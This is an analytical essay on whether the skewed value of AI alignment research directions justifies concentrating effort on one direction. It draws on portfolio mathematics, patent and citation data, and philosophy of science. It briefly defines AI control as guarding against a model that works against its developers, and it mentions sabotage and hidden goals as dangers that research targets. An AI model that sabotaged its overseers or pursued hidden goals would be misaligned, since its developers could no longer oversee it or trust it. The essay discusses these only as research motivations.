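# Heavy-tailed value of research directions and the case for concentrated alignment bets

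## The argument for concentrating on one alignment direction

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. It is part of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. *Defining alignment research* calls the concept fairly confused, since "alignment" is primarily a property of AI systems and not of research. The term's boundaries are loose, but the loose sense is enough for deciding how to divide people and money.

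Researchers have no agreed method for aligning very capable AI systems, so they pursue many research directions, or agendas, each with its own method and assumptions. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who could not settle it alone. In AI control, researchers assume that a model is actively working against them and design procedures that block sabotage while still getting useful work out of it. Pragmatic interpretability, as Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes it, applies light tools for reading a model's internal activity to concrete problems such as hidden goals, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.

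Each of these directions depends on claims about AI systems that could be false. Resolution, a nonprofit alignment organisation launched in 2026, points out that debate is useless if a safe outcome exists in theory but practical training never reaches it. The field is also much wider than these three examples. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and specifying, building and verifying them.

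Effort across the field is already uneven. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which adjusts a model step by step in response to its outputs, and between 10 and 50 work on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. These are rough figures from reviewers who spent about two hours on each entry.

Betting on a direction means committing effort to it before anyone knows what it will yield. A concentrated bet puts most of the effort of a researcher, an organisation or a field into one direction. A portfolio is the set of directions someone pursues at once and the share of effort each receives. For example, ten people on debate and ten on control make a portfolio split equally between the two. A bet on a direction is also a bet on its assumptions. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an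 earlier edition of Arb Research's survey, judged that the big AI companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, a family of methods, including debate, for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. The reviewers added that this bet relied on there being no huge jumps in capability and no irreversible errors in what a model learns from its training.

### The argument in steps

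The case for concentrated bets starts from a claim about how value is distributed across research directions. A direction's value is how much it lowers the chance that advanced AI does grave harm. Nobody can observe this value directly, but people can still reason about the shape of its distribution.

A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values are common enough that a few items can make up most of the total. Human height is not like this: among ten adults, the tallest accounts for little more than a tenth of their combined height. Now take ten research directions that would yield 60, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 units of value if one organisation gave each of them its full effort. The total is 100, and the best direction is worth more than the other nine together. (Ten numbers can only illustrate a heavy tail; a parameter called the tail index measures how heavy it is.)

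Some people conclude from a pattern of this kind that an alignment organisation should specialise. Their argument has three steps:

1. A few alignment directions will hold most of the value that the field ever produces.
2. An organisation that spreads its effort over many directions starves them, the best ones included.
3. Therefore an organisation should choose one direction and commit most of its effort to it.

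The same reasoning is familiar from start-up investing. Athenarium's *Vertical progress, contrarian questions and start-up notes* quotes Peter Thiel and Blake Masters's claim in *Zero to One* (2014) that the best investment in a successful venture fund equals or outperforms all the fund's other investments combined. A list of "don'ts" for founders that Fortune (2014) drew from the same book includes "Don't diversify." That advice is for people with one company to run, whereas the claim about funds describes investors who held many companies and found out only afterwards which one had outperformed the rest. So even in start-up investing, a skewed distribution of outcomes does not by itself justify buying a single company.

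### What the skew leaves open

A numerical example shows the gap between the first step and the conclusion. It uses the ten directions above, assumes that their values are additive, and compares an organisation that puts all its effort into one direction with an organisation that gives each of the ten a tenth of its effort.

| Circumstances | All effort on one direction | A tenth of the effort on each |
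|---|---|---|
| The organisation knows which direction is best; value grows in proportion to effort | 60 | 10 |
| It cannot tell the directions apart; value grows in proportion to effort | 10 on average | 10 |
| It cannot tell them apart; a direction yields nothing on less than half the organisation's effort | 10 on average | 0 |
| It cannot tell them apart; the first tenth of the effort brings half of a direction's value | 10 on average | 50 |

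Every row uses the same ten values, and so has the same skew, but concentrating returns six times as much as spreading in the top row and a fifth as much in the bottom row. If the organisation chooses blindly and value grows in proportion to effort, the two policies have the same average return, although the single bet returns 60 one time in ten and 10 or less otherwise.

The argument's second step, the claim that directions starve without enough effort, fills part of the gap. If a direction yields nothing below half the organisation's effort, spreading over ten is a mistake. But that conclusion follows from the threshold alone and doesn't depend on the heavy tail. If all ten directions had the same value of 10, concentrating on one would still yield 10 and spreading over all of them would yield 0. The threshold is also a reason to avoid spreading thinly, which is weaker advice than choosing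 a single direction. An organisation that splits its effort evenly between two directions reaches the threshold on both, and if value is proportional to effort once the threshold is met, it does as well on average as an organisation that backs one.

The conclusion would follow if four further conditions held, which the argument usually leaves unstated. First, a direction must yield more per person as people join it, at least up to the number the organisation can supply. Second, the organisation's advance estimates of value must be accurate enough to steer it to one of the few good directions. Third, the chosen direction must not be prone to fail for the same reasons as the rest of the field, so that if it fails, other people's work is still likely to hold up. Fourth, an organisation that has backed the wrong direction must be able to find this out and recover before the lost years do irreparable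 damage.

These conditions are separate from the question of how skewed the values are. An organisation that knew for certain that one direction would produce nine tenths of all the value in alignment research would still know very little about what to work on if it had no idea which direction that was. The heavy tail matters because it makes the other questions more important, especially whether the organisation can identify the best direction in advance. In the example, knowing the best direction is worth 50 extra units, but it would be worth nothing if all ten directions had the same value.

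### A researcher, an organisation and the whole field

The conclusion refers to "an organisation", but people make the same argument to individuals choosing a career and to funders who shape the field. The right answer can differ for each of the three, even when they agree on every fact about the directions.

An individual researcher has one working life and needs years to become good at anything. Splitting it over ten directions would produce a beginner in each. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, made this point in 2022: because a person has a limited ability to specialise and there are many people, it often makes sense for each to back the single approach with the highest expected value. They added that it would be a mistake to think about the whole field in the same way, since a field that puts all its resources into the best-looking option fails entirely if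 that option does not pay off. (Other researchers dispute the comparison with finance on which this partly rests, because they doubt that reducing variance is worth anything in itself here.)

A researcher who decides to work on only one direction still faces a hard choice about which one. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay on how to pick an alignment approach, warns that researchers who settle on something irrelevant because it suits their skills will have no impact. They would still do some good on a tractable approach that suited their skills less well. This warning is about which direction to pick, and it doesn't give one person a reason to pick several.

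For the field, the unit that matters is the combined result. Philosophers of science have studied this gap between the good choice for one scientist and the good choice for a community since well before alignment research existed. Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced the problem to Thomas Kuhn and asked when a community does better if some of its members keep working on the theory that the evidence disfavours. A small calculation shows why it might. Suppose a hundred researchers face two methods. The better-supported method has a 60 per cent chance of being sound and its rival 40 per cent, each independently of the other, and fifty people are enough to bring a sound method to completion. If all hundred follow the evidence, the field succeeds with probability 0.6. If fifty take each method, the field fails only when both are unsound, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24,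 and it succeeds with probability 0.76. (If a method needed more than fifty people, the even split would achieve nothing, so the returns to effort decide matters for a field too.)

The better result requires fifty people to spend their careers on a method that will probably fail. Kitcher thought this was a real difficulty. According to *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, he held that a rational truth-seeker pursues the better-supported theory, because work on a false doctrine tends to produce more falsehood. He therefore did not accept that scientists could avoid the difficulty by believing one theory while pursuing another. Magnus, in *Science and Rationality for One and All*, denies that the two kinds of rationality conflict and argues that the standard account omits some of what bears on rational belief. The difficulty is probably milder in alignment than in Kitcher's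 setting, because an engineer can build a debate experiment competently while thinking that control is the better direction, and an employer or funder can pay them to do so.

A harder problem is whether individuals who each concentrate on one direction will choose different ones. Hendrycks and Woodside's view that individuals may concentrate depends on this. If everyone works on the area they think most important, and their judgements are highly correlated, the field ends up in a few areas without anyone having decided that it should. In science generally, the hope has been that competition for credit spreads researchers out, because the priority rule rewards whoever makes a discovery first and a newcomer to a crowded theory has a poor chance of being first. Kitcher and Michael Strevens built influential models of this kind. According to the research page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan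 Muldoon and a co-author found that slightly weakening two key assumptions qualitatively changes how the models behave, so they cannot support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. Alignment has no better guarantee that researchers will spread out, so someone with a view of the whole field, most plausibly a funder, has to look at where people have gone.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, proposed that a research direction is worthwhile if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions about future AI. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical programme was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Under this test, a direction can deserve the field's support even if most individual researchers would be right not to work on it. The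 test's weakness is that it ranks directions by how unusual their assumptions are among the reasonable ones and gives little guidance on how much effort each should get.

An organisation falls between these two cases, and whether it should concentrate on one direction depends on how far it can rely on other groups to cover the rest. A nonprofit with a dozen staff in a varied field resembles an individual, because it can put everything into one direction and hardly change the field's portfolio. But when a company trains and releases the most capable models, their safety depends heavily on the methods the company itself has developed, and other groups' work on other directions helps only if the company adopts it.

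The organisation Resolution plans to work on several alignment directions while having the staff of each division concentrate on one area. Its founders, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, and that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets". They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They also credit small alignment teams with the advantages cited in favour of concentration, namely research focus, opinionated leadership and little time lost to coordination. They intend to keep these advantages by giving each research director wide autonomy over one area.

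They also give a reason to doubt that a second direction always takes resources from the first. Singular learning theory, the mathematical approach to neural networks that Timaeus works on, might show when during training to intervene on a model's behaviour, but not what the behaviour should be. Scalable oversight could supply that, so progress in either makes success in the other easier. They make this argument while setting up an organisation and raising money for it, and there are no results yet to check it against. If they are right, a direction's value depends partly on which others people are pursuing nearby, so the values do not simply add up, as the table above assumed.

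### One premise, opposite conclusions

Hendrycks and Woodside agree that research ability and impact are heavy-tailed, that a small amount of research will provide most of the value, and that even in a diverse portfolio a few grants will account for the vast majority of the impact. But they conclude that the field should diversify by trying many directions, because in their view nobody can fully know in advance where the tails lie in a large and complex system. Advocates of concentration conclude from the same distribution that the field should find the best direction and put all its resources into it. The two sides disagree about how well anyone can identify the best directions in advance, so more evidence of skew would not change either side's conclusion.

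Hendrycks and Woodside also argue for breadth, based on their account of where heavy tails originate. A researcher's output depends on factors such as time, judgement, computing power and collaborators, which behave more like terms in a product than terms in a sum. The few people who are strong on all of them therefore outdo everyone else by a wide margin. But a product with one term near zero is itself near zero, so they warn against neglecting any factor on which safety depends in order to push the most important one. The warning is sound for factors that do multiply, such as a working alignment technique and a company willing to bear the cost of using it. It does not apply to two rival techniques for the same job, since either would do without the other. The case for funding both has to rest on the chance that one fails while the other works.

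## How skewed the value of research directions is

The ten directions in the earlier example had invented values, with the best one worth 60 units out of 100. Nobody has measured whether the values of real alignment directions are that skewed. The closest things people have measured are inventions and scientific papers, and two families of distribution describe most of the results.

### Two distributions and the share of the top tenth

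In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a value exceeds x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. Doubling x divides that chance by 2^α, however large x is. Chen and Wang note in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) that the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below.

For α above 1, a short derivation gives the share of the total that the top fraction p holds. A fraction p of items exceeds the cut-off θ × p^(−1/α). Items above any cut-off average α/(α − 1) times that cut-off, and the overall mean is the same multiple of θ. Dividing the top group's total by the overall total leaves

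share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α).

The top tenth therefore holds 22 per cent of the total at α = 3 and 46 per cent at α = 1.5. The rule that a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth fits only one tail index. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives the index at which the top fraction f holds a share 1 − f as α = log f / log(f/(1 − f)), which is about 1.16 for f = 0.2. With α = 1.16, the formula above also gives the top fifth 80 per cent.

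The formula no longer applies when α is 1 or less. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out that the share of the total held by any top fraction, even the top 1%, then approaches 100%. In a large but finite sample with α below 1, the total is on average about 1/(1 − α) times the largest item, so at α = 0.5 the best item is worth roughly as much as all the others together.

A value is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. The skew then depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. Weighting each item by its value moves the bell curve to the right by σ standard deviations, which gives

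share of the top fraction p = Φ(σ − z).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability p. For the top tenth, z is 1.28, so σ = 1.5 gives Φ(1.5 − 1.28) = Φ(0.22), or 59 per cent.

| Distribution | Share of the top tenth | Share of the top hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 22% | 5% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
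| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 73% | 53% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 39% | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 59% | 20% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.5 | 89% | 57% |

Lognormal and Pareto distributions are easy to confuse. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) fits a power law, the form that a Pareto tail takes, to the upper tail of lognormal data. The two match over a long range and diverge only at the last few points. The top tenth holds 46 per cent of the total in both a lognormal with σ = 1.19 and a Pareto with α = 1.5, but the top thousandth holds 3 per cent in the lognormal and 10 per cent in the Pareto. Alignment has far fewer than a thousand research directions, so the size of σ or α matters more here than the choice of distribution.

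### Returns from patents and drugs

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) draws on eight data sets about the returns from inventions and innovations. The top tenth of each sample accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) describes the samples in detail. The last column below gives the σ of a lognormal that would produce each share.

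| Sample | Number of items | Share of the top tenth | Equivalent σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 2.5 |
| Patents of US origin | 222 | 81–85% | 2.2–2.3 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 2.3 |
| Patents licensed by six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 2.7–2.8 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.4 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.2 |

(Investments in start-ups came out between the patents and the drugs.)

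The German and US samples contain only patents whose holders had paid renewal fees for the full term, 16,075 marks in all. A sample of all patents would have included many nearly worthless ones, so the top tenth's share would probably have been higher. However, the values come from surveys and interviews with the owners, and a few very large answers, including one of about a billion marks for a German patent, dominate the total.

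Estimates from a different method are lower. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reproduces the economist Ariel Pakes's 1986 estimates that the top tenth of patents held 69 per cent of the value in France, 56 per cent in the United Kingdom and 47 per cent in Germany. Pakes inferred value from owners' decisions to keep paying renewal fees. Renewal shows that a patent is worth at least the fee but not how much more, so the estimated value of the top patents depends heavily on the shape the economist assumes for the distribution. The German patents in his data are also older. Even so, the gap between 47 and 88 per cent for Germany is a reason not to rely on any single figure for how skewed the value of inventions is.

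There is good evidence that these returns are extremely skewed, but only weak evidence that their mean is infinite. For the most valuable quarter or so of each sample, Scherer and colleagues estimated tail indices between 0.43 and 0.97, except for the drugs, where they were above 1. Taken literally, an index below 1 implies an infinite mean, so the sample average never converges as the sample grows. But where the researchers had individual values, the full distribution deviated from the Pareto line, and a lognormal, whose mean is always finite, fitted best in most cases. Scherer (1996) had reached the same conclusion in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, using data on university royalties, drugs and start-ups.

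The drug sample is the least skewed, and Scherer and colleagues suggest this may be because several patents often protect one drug. A research direction also combines several advances, usually many more than a drug does.

### Multiplication, luck and attention

Hendrycks and Woodside attribute heavy tails partly to factors that multiply. A product of many independent factors is approximately lognormal, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. If each factor's logarithm has standard deviation s, the logarithm of a product of k factors has standard deviation σ = s√k. If a typical deviation doubles or halves a factor, s is about 0.69, and the top tenth of outcomes holds about 28 per cent of the total with one factor, 47 per cent with three and 82 per cent with ten.

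Multiplying factors doesn't by itself guarantee much skew. Scherer and colleagues took average success rates from corporate research projects: 0.57 for meeting the technical goals, 0.65 for then reaching the market, and 0.74 for then earning an adequate return. They simulated 156 firms, drew three probabilities for each from ranges around these averages, and multiplied them. The top tenth of firms earned only 23.8 per cent of the profits, because the factors varied too little.

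Repeated multiplication reproduced the skew much better. In another simulation, the same authors started 100 imaginary companies at $1,000 each and multiplied each company's value by a random number every month. Monthly growth averaged 1.03 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.6 per cent. The top tenth of companies held 31 per cent of the total value after two years and 67 per cent after ten, close to the 62 per cent they found among 110 real companies. The imaginary companies all had the same prospects at the start, so the skew came entirely from luck. The correlation between a company's value after two years and its value after ten was only 0.2.

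Luck alone did not explain the skew in the value of inventions. When the authors simulated firms racing to exploit an innovation, the top tenth took between 23 and 27 per cent of the profits if the possible prizes were spread evenly. Their share came close to the observed shares, reaching up to 55 per cent, only when the sizes of the prizes were themselves skewed. The authors inferred that innovators face opportunities of very unequal size. Luck and unequal opportunities probably both affect alignment research too, but only the differences in opportunity exist before the work begins, so only they could help anyone choose a direction.

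Under preferential attachment, which Hendrycks and Woodside also discuss, whatever already has a lot of something tends to gain more of it. For example, a well-known paper gets more citations because it is well known. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, followed 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s and found that a power law with a tail index of 2.15 fitted all but 0.045 per cent of them. The remaining papers, fewer than 200, had even more citations than the power law predicts. This runaway growth began at around 1,000 to 1,500 citations, and the pattern of a paper's earlier citations could predict it.

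Multiplication can describe real value, as in the earlier case of a working technique that needs a company willing to use it, but preferential attachment mainly describes attention. A direction with an early lead in papers, funding and students can become the largest in the field without being the most useful. The attention adds value only if the newcomers accomplish something the first researchers would not have.

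### What citations add

Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues (2010) did the most thorough citation study, *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates*. They counted the citations that 3.7 million articles from 1998 to 2002 received over five years. On average across the sub-fields, about 69 per cent of articles had fewer citations than the mean, and these received at most 21 per cent of all citations. The top 9 to 10 per cent received about 44 per cent.

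Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, arrived at nearly the same figure by a different method. They divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that one lognormal with σ² = 1.3 fitted every discipline they studied. This means σ is 1.14, so by the share formula the top tenth of articles receive 44 per cent of citations. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested the claim on a larger scale and found that many fields have fairly similar distributions, but quite a few depart from the common shape.

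Power laws describe only the extreme top of these citation distributions. In the sub-fields studied by Albarrán and colleagues, the power-law tail contained on average 2 per cent of articles and 13.5 per cent of citations, with tail indices mostly above 2.5. (Citation studies usually report the density exponent, which is the tail index plus 1; the figures here are converted.) *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) rejects a pure power law in about half of the fields in another large database. Computer science, the field closest to alignment, may have a heavier tail. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) puts the tail index at 1.8 for journal articles and 1.38 for conference papers, and machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. But the conference tail contained only 260 papers, or 3 per cent of the conference sample, and the most cited paper had 2,707 citations.

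It is disputed how much of this skew reflects merit. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) proposes a model in which a paper's citations are the product of its intrinsic quality, the average growth in citations and a series of random shocks. In the model, the influence of the shocks fades with time until relative citations measure only quality. That conclusion is built into the model, which has no separate measure of quality to check it against. Radicchi and colleagues themselves warn that a citation often does not reflect the scientific merit of the cited work and is not meant to.

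Even if citations measured merit perfectly, a skew among papers would not establish a skew among directions. Suppose each direction consisted of 50 papers whose values were independent draws from a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.14. Good and bad papers would largely average out, and the top tenth of directions would hold only about 15 per cent of the total value. For directions to be as skewed as papers, the papers within a direction have to succeed or fail together. They probably do to a considerable extent, because they share a method and assumptions. If debate can't work in practice, for instance, most papers that refine it lose their value together. This shared dependence is a better reason to expect skew among alignment directions than any citation count.

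### What people can count in alignment

No comparable data exist for alignment. The catastrophe that the research is meant to prevent has not happened, and nobody can rerun history without one direction to see whether the risk would have been higher. The available measures are papers, citations and adoption by AI companies. (Expert ratings are forecasts of value and raise separate questions.)

Papers are the easiest output to count. Arb Research's survey for 2025 lists outputs under 74 headings, with between 2 and 57 entries each. The seven longest lists hold 229 of the 772 entries, or 30 per cent, so output is much less skewed than citations or patents. The longest list is a catch-all for attempts to make current models misbehave. The second longest has 44 entries on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity down into interpretable components. Debate has 6. These counts mostly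 reflect how many people work on a topic and how easily it yields a publishable result. They also depend on where the reviewers drew the boundaries between topics, so splitting the catch-all into five headings would lower the measured skew.

Citations at least show which papers other researchers noticed. But they overstate the value of directions that many people already work on, and of methods that are useful for building ordinary products. They also don't capture the value of a result that persuades people to leave a direction, because researchers stop citing papers about a method once they abandon it.

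Adoption is the closest of the three measures to actual risk reduction, since a safety technique can't make a model safer unless somebody applies it. Iterative alignment would rank far ahead of everything else by this measure, because most large AI companies use it on their models. But companies have commercial reasons to use it, since the same training makes a model more helpful to customers. Measuring adoption also leaves out methods meant for systems that don't exist yet, and outsiders can't always tell what a company uses internally.

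If alignment directions resembled inventions or papers, the top 10% would hold between 40% and 90% of the value. It is reasonable to expect some directions to be worth many times more than others, but there is no basis for a specific tail index, because that range is wide and the resemblance is an assumption.

### The ceiling on value

If an alignment research direction's value is the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, it can't be worth more than the whole probability. Profit has no such upper limit, and this one restricts how heavy the tail can be. If the risk would be 20 per cent without any alignment research, the best conceivable direction is worth 20 percentage points. The mean is therefore finite, so values can't literally follow a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1.

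Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models for quantities known to be finite, such as financial losses, because these models often fit the data better. That defence is most convincing when the observed values are far below the maximum possible value. It is less convincing for alignment research, because the best directions might come close to that maximum.

Even with a ceiling on their value, research directions can differ greatly in value. A direction that lowers the risk by 10 points is worth a thousand times as much as one that lowers it by a hundredth of a point. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1 that is cut off at a maximum, the top tenth holds 52 per cent of the total if the maximum is 100 times the minimum, and 75 per cent if it is 10,000 times the minimum. The concentration of value therefore depends on how small the smallest contributions are as well as on how large the largest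 can be.

Some people would rather count the lives or the future that a catastrophe would destroy. This makes the numbers enormous, but it multiplies the value of every direction by the same amount, so each direction's share of the total stays the same.

A research direction can also have negative value, which neither the Pareto nor the lognormal distribution allows. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that some safety research speeds up the development of more capable AI, and a direction that does this could raise the risk on balance. If one direction lowers the risk by 6 points and another raises it by 2, the good direction accounts for 150 per cent of the net 4-point reduction, and avoiding the harmful one is worth a third as much as pursuing the good one.

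### How results combine

The shares calculated so far assume that the values of directions can be added together. The ceiling already makes this assumption doubtful, because if there are 20 points of risk to remove and one direction removes 15, the others can remove at most 5 between them.

Suppose three directions, A, B and C, succeed independently with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their results can combine in different ways.

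- **They add up.** Each direction addresses a separate danger that contributes 10 points of risk, and success removes it. Pursuing all three lowers the risk by 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 points on average.
- **Only the best counts.** All three are methods for the same job, which removes 10 points of risk, and one working method is enough. At least one works with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.748, so the expected reduction is 7.48 points.
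- **The job takes all three.** The same 10 points disappear only if every direction succeeds. That has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018, so the expected reduction is 0.18 points.

One way to measure what a direction contributes is to ask how much the field would lose without it.

| Rule | Expected reduction with all three | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
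| They add up | 10.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the best counts | 7.48 | 3.78 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| The job takes all three | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The success probabilities are the same in every row. When the values add, A contributes 6 times as much as C. When only the best result counts, A contributes 13.5 times as much, because C matters only if both of the others fail. When all three must succeed, they contribute equally.

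The rule also affects where extra effort should go. Suppose some additional work could raise one direction's chance of success by 0.1. Under addition it gains 1 point wherever it goes. When only the best counts, it gains 0.63 points on A and 0.28 on C, which favours the leader. When the job takes all three, it gains 0.03 points on A and 0.18 on C, so the weakest direction is the best place for it. (This assumes that the improvement costs the same everywhere, which it rarely does.)

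Patents interact in similar ways, which may have affected the evidence above. Scherer and colleagues generated 200 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, then let neighbouring values raise or lower one another at random. The result deviated from a pure Pareto distribution in the same direction as their real data. The distribution of measured returns is therefore an imperfect record of what each invention would have been worth alone.

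Alignment research has examples of all three rules. Unlearning dangerous knowledge and preventing a model from sabotaging its developers address different dangers, so their benefits roughly add up. Two versions of debate compete to do the same job, so once the better one works, the other adds little. When one imperfect measure can catch what another misses, the value of having both falls between these two cases. Singular learning theory and scalable oversight are, according to Resolution, two parts of one job. If that is right, neither can be said to hold most of the value, and extra effort does the most good on whichever is further from working.

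## Why a heavy tail without foresight favours breadth

Suppose an organisation knows that alignment directions differ enormously in value but has no idea which ones are good. It can then treat each direction as an independent draw from the same distribution. Whether it should take one draw or many depends on how the results combine, and two of the rules described earlier give quite different answers.

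### When only the best result counts

If several directions are rival methods for the same job, the organisation gets the value of the best one. The chance that all n draws fall below some level x is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single draw does. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α above 1, one draw is worth α/(α − 1) on average, and the nth draw multiplies the expected best result by n/(n − 1/α).

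At α = 1.5, one draw has an expected value of 3.0. The second draw multiplies the expected best by 1.5 and the tenth by only 1.07, but the expected best of ten draws is 12.6. An exponential distribution has a much lighter tail, because the chance of exceeding x shrinks by the same factor with each unit increase in x. The nth draw from it adds 1/n of the mean to the expected best, so with a mean of 3.0 the expected best of ten is 8.8. The table also includes a lognormal distribution with the same mean and σ = 1.5.

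| Number of draws | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 53 | 58 |

The expected best of two draws happens to be the same under the exponential and Pareto distributions. From the third draw onwards it is higher under the Pareto, where the tenth draw adds 0.8, compared with 0.3 under the exponential. For large n, the expected best of n Pareto draws grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so ten times as many draws multiply it by about 4.6 at α = 1.5. Under the exponential, ten times as many draws add only a fixed amount, about 6.9 here. The lognormal has the highest expected best at ten draws, but the Pareto overtakes it by one hundred draws.

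These averages depend on rare, very large results. The median best of ten draws is 6.1 for the Pareto and 8.1 for the exponential. An organisation that tries ten heavy-tailed directions will usually find something moderately good, and occasionally something far better.

A ceiling on value removes part of this advantage. If no direction can be worth more than 20 times the minimum, ten Pareto draws raise the expected best from 2.6 to about 8.2, a factor of 3.2 instead of 4.2. The exponential's factor stays at about 2.9, so the heavier tail still favours breadth more than the exponential does, but only slightly.

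So far, each draw has stood for a direction pursued with full effort, so ten draws need ten times the budget of one. An organisation with a fixed budget has to divide it among its directions.

### When results add up

Suppose that the values of directions add together and that a direction's value grows in proportion to the effort it receives, so an organisation that puts a share w of its effort into a direction worth X gets wX from it. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the values are independent draws from one Pareto distribution with α at or below 1, so that the mean is infinite, a more even split of effort gives the total value a higher chance of exceeding any given level above its minimum.

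Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. As Chen and Wang explain, it means that one can pair the outcomes of the two splits, without changing how likely each outcome is, so that the more even split does at least as well in every pair. Anyone who prefers more value to less will therefore choose the more even split, whatever their attitude to risk. Giving every direction the same share is the best policy, and it improves with each direction added.

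"More even" here refers to what mathematicians call majorization. One split is more even than another with the same total if it can be reached from the other by repeatedly moving effort from a direction with a larger share to one with a smaller share, without widening the gap between them. For example, moving 10 points from the first direction to the third turns 60/30/10 into 50/30/20, which is more even. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. 60/20/20 has a larger top share than 50/45/5, but 50/45/5 has a smaller bottom share, so the theorem does not determine which is better.

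Comparing one full bet with four quarter bets shows why this result holds. A quarter bet needs a direction four times as valuable to reach the same total, but the divided portfolio has four chances to find one. With α = 0.5, a direction has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum value and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 400 times. Four chances at 5 per cent give the divided portfolio at least an 18.5 per cent chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum, nearly twice that of the full bet. With α = 1.5, the chances for a single direction fall to 0.1 per cent and 0.0125 per cent, so the divided portfolio's chance is about 0.05 per cent, half that of the full bet. In general, splitting equally over n directions multiplies the chance of a very large total by roughly n^(1 − α), which is greater than 1 only when α is below 1.

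Chen and colleagues extend the theorem in ways that suit research. Many directions yield nothing unless some assumption about AI systems is true. The more even split is still at least as good if every direction has the same chance of its assumption being true and that chance is unrelated to how valuable the direction would then be. The assumptions can be related to one another in any way. The result also holds for one form of positive dependence, in which a common shock raises or lowers all the values together.

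The theorem is otherwise rather fragile, because its proof relies on the exact form of the Pareto distribution. The St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, closely resembles a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and has an infinite mean. Yet Chen and colleagues show that equal shares in three such lotteries have a 76.2 per cent chance of paying less than 8, compared with 75 per cent for one whole lottery. Doubling the number of lotteries, however, never makes the outcome worse.

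For losses, the advice is the opposite. If the draws are independent losses with infinite mean, an even split is more likely than a single draw to exceed any given loss, so a decision-maker should put the whole exposure in one draw. Whether the extreme values are gains or losses therefore matters more in this setting than the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

### Finite means and attitude to risk

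The theorem fails when the mean is finite. Every split of the effort then has the same expected value, because each unit of effort yields the same average value wherever it goes. A split that was more likely than another to exceed any given level would have a higher expected value, so no such split can exist. Chen and colleagues prove that splits cannot be ranked this way when the values are independent and identically distributed with a finite mean, unless the values are constant.

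If the mean is finite, an even split makes the total less variable without raising its average. Chen and colleagues prove that an expected-utility maximiser prefers the more even split for all such distributions if and only if their utility function is concave, meaning each extra unit of value is worth no more to them than the one before. A risk-neutral decision-maker has no reason to prefer any split, and a risk-seeking one prefers to concentrate.

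Alignment is on the finite side because its value has a ceiling. Someone minimising the probability of catastrophe is also indifferent to risk when value is measured in probability points, because a certain reduction of 5 points and an even chance of 10 points or nothing leave the same overall probability of catastrophe. So when results add up, returns are proportional to effort and the organisation is choosing blindly, a heavy tail gives neither concentration nor breadth an advantage on average, which is why the two policies tied at 10 in the corresponding row of the first example.

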